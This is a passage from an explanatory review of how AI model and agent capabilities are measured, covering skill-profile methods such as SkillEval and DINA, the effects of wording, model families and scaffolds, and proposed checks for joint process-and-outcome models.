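SkillEval's profiles are very stable across training runs. Arda and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, and the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a rival method which scores each language model on many unnamed abilities, the correlation was about 0. Rotating IRTNet's results to align the runs as closely as possible raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43.

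SkillEval's advantage comes largely from its fixed Q-matrix, which ties each number in the profile to the same questions in every run. Any fixed grouping would help in this way. If an analyst sorted the questions alphabetically into 100 groups and reported each model's accuracy in every group, the profile would be the same every time, even though the groups have nothing to do with skills.

The results on predictive power are more mixed. The table shows how often each method gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

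| Method | Questions that other models had answered | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| IRT with one ability per model | 86.2% | Cannot predict |
| IRTNet | 81.4% to 81.7% | 75.0% to 75.4% |
| SkillEval | 81.7% | 72.2% |

Ordinary IRT did best on familiar questions because it estimates each question's difficulty directly from the answers. Good difficulty estimates improved these predictions more than modeling 100 skills did.

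Arda and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know an individual model's profile, using SkillEval to predict the answers of 200 language models that it had not been trained on. SkillEval scored 68.2% when every model was given the same average profile and 69.3% when each profile was estimated from 7,618 answers. Most of its ability to predict which questions a model will get right therefore comes from information about the questions rather than about that model's particular strengths.

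The profiles are more useful for predicting benchmark scores and for choosing which language model should answer each question. Using individual profiles reduced the average error in predicting a benchmark score from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. When SkillEval chose the model for each question, 65.7% of the answers were correct, compared with 61.6% when the strongest model answered every question.

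These gains depend on training with similar questions. When the researchers left two of the five benchmarks out of training, SkillEval's score on them fell to 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. On the instruction-following benchmark, a randomly chosen model was right more often than the one SkillEval chose (43.7% against 41.0%).

*Beyond Scores* reports better results on new questions, from 80% to 89% within a benchmark and from 77% to 86% across benchmarks. But its comparison methods score about 50% almost by design. For instance, the version of IRT it tests assumes every new question is equally difficult, so it can't rank one question above another. A harder baseline would be the average profile of all 41 models, similar to the SkillEval baseline that scored 68.2%.

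To check that the skills are meaningful, Arda and colleagues asked three people with engineering degrees whether 780 questions needed the skills assigned to them. A majority said yes for 83.6% of the questions. The reviewers saw revised skill names, and nobody asked them whether a question needed any skills missing from the Q-matrix. Some groupings look odd. For example, the skill called "Quadratic Formula" covers a question about the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges, which doesn't need that formula.

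In their most revealing check, they tested whether estimated mastery predicts accuracy on new questions for the same skill after accounting for simpler scores. For comparison, they shuffled the skill labels among new questions from the same benchmark.

| Scores taken into account | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
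| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

With overall accuracy accounted for, much of the remaining correlation persisted after shuffling, so it came from differences between benchmarks. Almost no correlation remained after also accounting for the benchmarks' own subtasks. The subtasks may well need different skills, but SkillEval's names for those skills add little information beyond the 38 subtask scores.

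The data also don't determine how many skills there are, because SkillEval predicted answers to new questions about equally well with anywhere from 50 to 500.

*Beyond Scores* judges validity by comparing each estimated ability with accuracy on the questions tagged with that ability. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. This is a weak test because the method estimates abilities from those same answers. Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is a stronger test, and the median correlation was 0.66. But a single general maths ability could also produce that result, because strong models would score well on every skill in every benchmark.

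In the DINA study, the fitted model implies that a language model with all the skills a question requires still fails about half the time, which is hard to call mastery. (The paper reports an average slip parameter of 0.53, although its notation would make this the success rate.) Perhaps the Q-matrix leaves out skills that the problems need, or the skills aren't all-or-nothing. Average mastery across the 28 skills also correlated at 0.96 with plain accuracy, so accuracy alone would have given mostly the same overall ranking.

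### Errors that don't average out

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, even when the evaluator only reports an average. An average treats each mark as

observed mark = true score + random error

where the error is zero on average and unrelated to ability. IRT models and CDMs make a similar assumption about whatever the skills don't explain.

For AI systems, Jo and Wilson consider this assumption plainly false. Models respond to wording, settings and earlier context in systematic ways, so a more realistic version is

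observed mark = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often from the same writers, so the effect of wording may not cancel out across questions. Suppose the writers' shared style lowers an agent's accuracy by five points. The random error would be about three points with 250 questions and about half a point with 10,000. The five-point error would stay the same, so the extra questions would make the wrong accuracy estimate look more certain.

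One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as picking a rhyming word or spotting sarcasm, with 20 rewordings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 points above or below the average over the rewordings. On the rhyming task, the original wording hurt one Llama model but helped one Qwen model and one Gemma model. On questions about causes, two pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

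In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were up to about eight points on movie recommendations and somewhat larger on science questions. All these models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

In a diagnostic model, an effect of format can look like a missing skill. Suppose an agent reads policies well in prose but badly in tables, and every reading probe uses a table. The agent will fail most of them, and DINA will classify it as lacking the reading skill. Its errors will also cluster for a reason the listed skills don't explain, which violates local independence. Presenting each policy in several formats would expose the problem.

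The list of skills matters as much as the wording. Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers with a CDM and with a network model in which some skills depend on others. The CDM could only attribute poor results on movie recommendations to weak social reasoning. The network model also included world knowledge, attributed much of the failure to a lack of it, and rated the AI models' social reasoning markedly higher.

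### Who is taking the test?

Thousands of language models sounds like plenty of test-takers, but most of them are variants of a few base models, such as Llama and Qwen. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples of related people:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of test-takers, m is the size of each family and r is the correlation within a family. If 3,000 language models came from ten equal families and r were only 0.1, an estimate of how hard a question is would be about as precise as one from 97 unrelated models.

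Model families may also differ in which skills go together. Arda and colleagues searched five families separately for links between skills, where models that had the rarer skill nearly always had the more common one. For any two families, only 9% to 31% of the links found in either appeared in both. Some of that disagreement may be noise, but a link found among Llama models needs checking on Gemma models before anyone applies it to them.

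New versions raise a similar problem. The 200 language models in SkillEval's test of new test-takers came from the same collection as its training data, so the test didn't cover a later generation. If a shortcut is common in one generation and rare in the next, a guessing parameter estimated from the first will be wrong for the second. An evaluator can check for this by giving both generations some of the same items and estimating the parameters separately for each.

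For agents, it isn't even obvious what the test-taker is. An agent's results depend on its language model and on its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each part its own ability and add the two:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

For example, a language model of ability 1 on a task of difficulty 1 would pass 62% of the time with a scaffold of ability 0.5 and 38% of the time with one of ability −0.5.

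They fitted this model to public results from four coding benchmarks, then used it to predict the results of new pairings of a language model and a scaffold, each of which had appeared in other pairings. In the table, 50% is again the score expected from guessing, and the upper limit comes from an IRT model fitted to data that included the results being predicted.

| Benchmark | Task's average pass rate | Model and scaffold abilities | Upper limit |
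|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85.2% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.9% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

Simple addition therefore works well for the pairings people have tried so far. It cannot account for a special fit between a language model and a scaffold, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may stop working as developers train models alongside particular scaffolds. Their analysis also leaves out agents that use several language models.

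A single ability score for each scaffold can't show which skill the scaffold improves. A record of observed facts, like the one in *LedgerAgent*, might help an agent combine evidence but not help it understand the rules. The model could estimate each scaffold's effect on each skill separately, but this would require many more pairings. The model also uses only pass-or-fail marks, and Ge and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

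### Are process and outcome separate abilities?

Reading a situation and acting in it are separate abilities only if some agents are consistently better at one than their skill at the other would suggest. Frequent mismatches between process and outcome don't show this, because they can occur by chance. Even if every agent were exactly as good at reading as at acting, some would still misread one situation and act wrongly in another.

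In Li and colleagues' results, the share of situations read correctly and the share acted on correctly correlate at 0.83 across the six systems in the earlier tables. With so few systems, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.98. Two separate scores would be essential if it were near the bottom of that range, but one of them would be nearly redundant if it were near the top.

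There is better evidence that language models can have more than one ability within a single field. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models 1,040 planning problems of eight types, under up to three main conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and working with a scratchpad. They compared IRT models with one to four abilities. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities whose success rates multiply:

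P(correct) = P(success on ability 1) × P(success on ability 2)

Under this formula, a model with success rates of 88% and 27% would solve 24% of problems. In the usual version of IRT, which adds the two abilities, it would solve 73%. In the planning data, the additive version with two abilities fit worse than a version with one ability on measures that penalize complexity.

The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning, which includes judging whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. They call the second structural enumeration, which includes working out which states can ever be reached. Increasing model size and having models write out their reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration.

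Using two abilities instead of one improved prediction modestly, from 84.7% to 86.1% of held-back answers. An experiment supports the interpretation more strongly. On problems about which situations are reachable, a complete and correct list of reachable states raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and misleading lists lowered accuracy. In the fitted model, the correct lists raised the second ability and left the first unchanged. However, the lists barely helped with the other two types of problem that depend mainly on the second ability.

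The study estimates both abilities from outcome marks, so it separates two kinds of planning, not process from outcome. In a side experiment that comes closer to separating process from outcome, the researchers trained a simple classifier to judge proposed answers from a language model's internal activations. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the model's own stated judgments were right 50%. In 32% of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong. This looks like a sound process with a wrong outcome, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

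*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) compares outcomes with written reasoning more directly. It scores seven language models on four benchmarks for accuracy, consistency between runs, robustness to rewording, efficiency, stability, and coherence. The coherence score depends on whether an automatic classifier finds contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the reasoning.

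Accuracy, consistency, robustness and efficiency were strongly correlated with one another, partly because of how they were defined. The researchers measured robustness only on questions that a model had first answered correctly, and their efficiency score also depends on accuracy. Coherence had no statistically significant correlation with any of the other five measures.

That could mean that coherence is a separate dimension, but the small sample or noise in the measure could also explain it. The analysis has 28 data points, one for each pairing of a language model and a benchmark, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. The study could easily have missed a weaker relationship. Şenol and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores from this kind of classifier correlated with human judgments at 0.453 or less, which suggests that the measure may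 be noisy. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else.

Neighbouring sentences can also agree with each other and still be wrong. An agent might incorrectly write that the policy sends every refund to a gift card, and that it will therefore refund the gift card. Those statements are coherent, but a process mark based on the real policy would be 0. Such a mark could be much more closely related to outcomes than coherence is.

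A better test would give many unrelated agents several process marks and several outcome marks on each type of task. The analyst could then fit two models, one with a single ability and one with two, and let marks from the same task be related in both. If the two-ability model predicted held-out marks no better than the other, a single ability would be enough.

### Four checks for a joint model

Before fitting a joint model to data from real agents, an analyst should test it on simulated data. The analyst invents skill profiles and parameters, simulates the marks they would produce, fits the model to those marks and checks how closely its estimates match the invented values.

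The DINA study of maths problems simulated test-takers with up to 30 skills. With 1,000 questions and guessing and slip parameters of 0.3, the model classified 98% of individual skills correctly, but it got a test-taker's whole profile right only 51% to 61% of the time. Increasing the number of test-takers from 1,000 to 3,000 barely helped, while doubling the number of questions raised whole-profile accuracy to over 90%. The real data had only 903 questions, and possibly a smaller difference between test-takers with and without the skills, so the profiles estimated from it may be less accurate than the simulated ones with 1,000 questions.

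Simulations should use realistic numbers of agents. Suppose 18 agents take a test and nine of them lack a skill. Even if the analyst knew which nine, an estimated guessing parameter of 0.3 for a single item would be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The simulations should also include marks that depend on each other and Q-matrices with mistakes, because real data will have both.

The model must also reproduce all four combinations of marks, not just the two totals. The table compares JEV's real results with those of a model that matches JEV's totals for reading and acting but treats the two as unrelated.

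| Result | JEV's share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Right reading, wrong action | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Lucky-correct | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| Both wrong | 6.4% | 3.9% |

This model would miss more than a third of the double failures while getting both totals exactly right. The analyst should compare the four shares for each task type and each agent family, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figures.

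The model should predict results on new tasks as well as fit old data. Holding back random marks is too easy a test, because the training data still includes the same agents on the same tasks. Holding back whole types of task is harder. On SWE-bench Pro, one version of the method by Ge and colleagues scored 76% on new tasks when they trained it on other tasks from the same benchmark, but 67% when they trained it only on three other benchmarks. Analysts should also hold back whole families of agents. They should check whether agents pass 70% of the time on tasks with a predicted pass rate of 70%, because the scores quoted here only measure whether a model ranks results in the right order.

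The joint model then has to do better than simply reporting the process rate and the outcome rate side by side. Both approaches should have the same information about how hard each task is. Otherwise the joint model might do better only because it had information about which tasks are easy, which is part of the reason the methods in several of these studies did better.

This comparison is most informative for agents with equal totals but different combinations of marks, like the two agents with 70 correct marks of each kind. An evaluator could give both agents new versions of the tasks in which the usual false beliefs no longer lead to the right action. From the two rates alone, the evaluator would expect equal results. A joint model should predict that the agent with 30 lucky-correct results will do worse, and by how much. If it can't, the evaluator has no reason to use it instead of the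 two rates.
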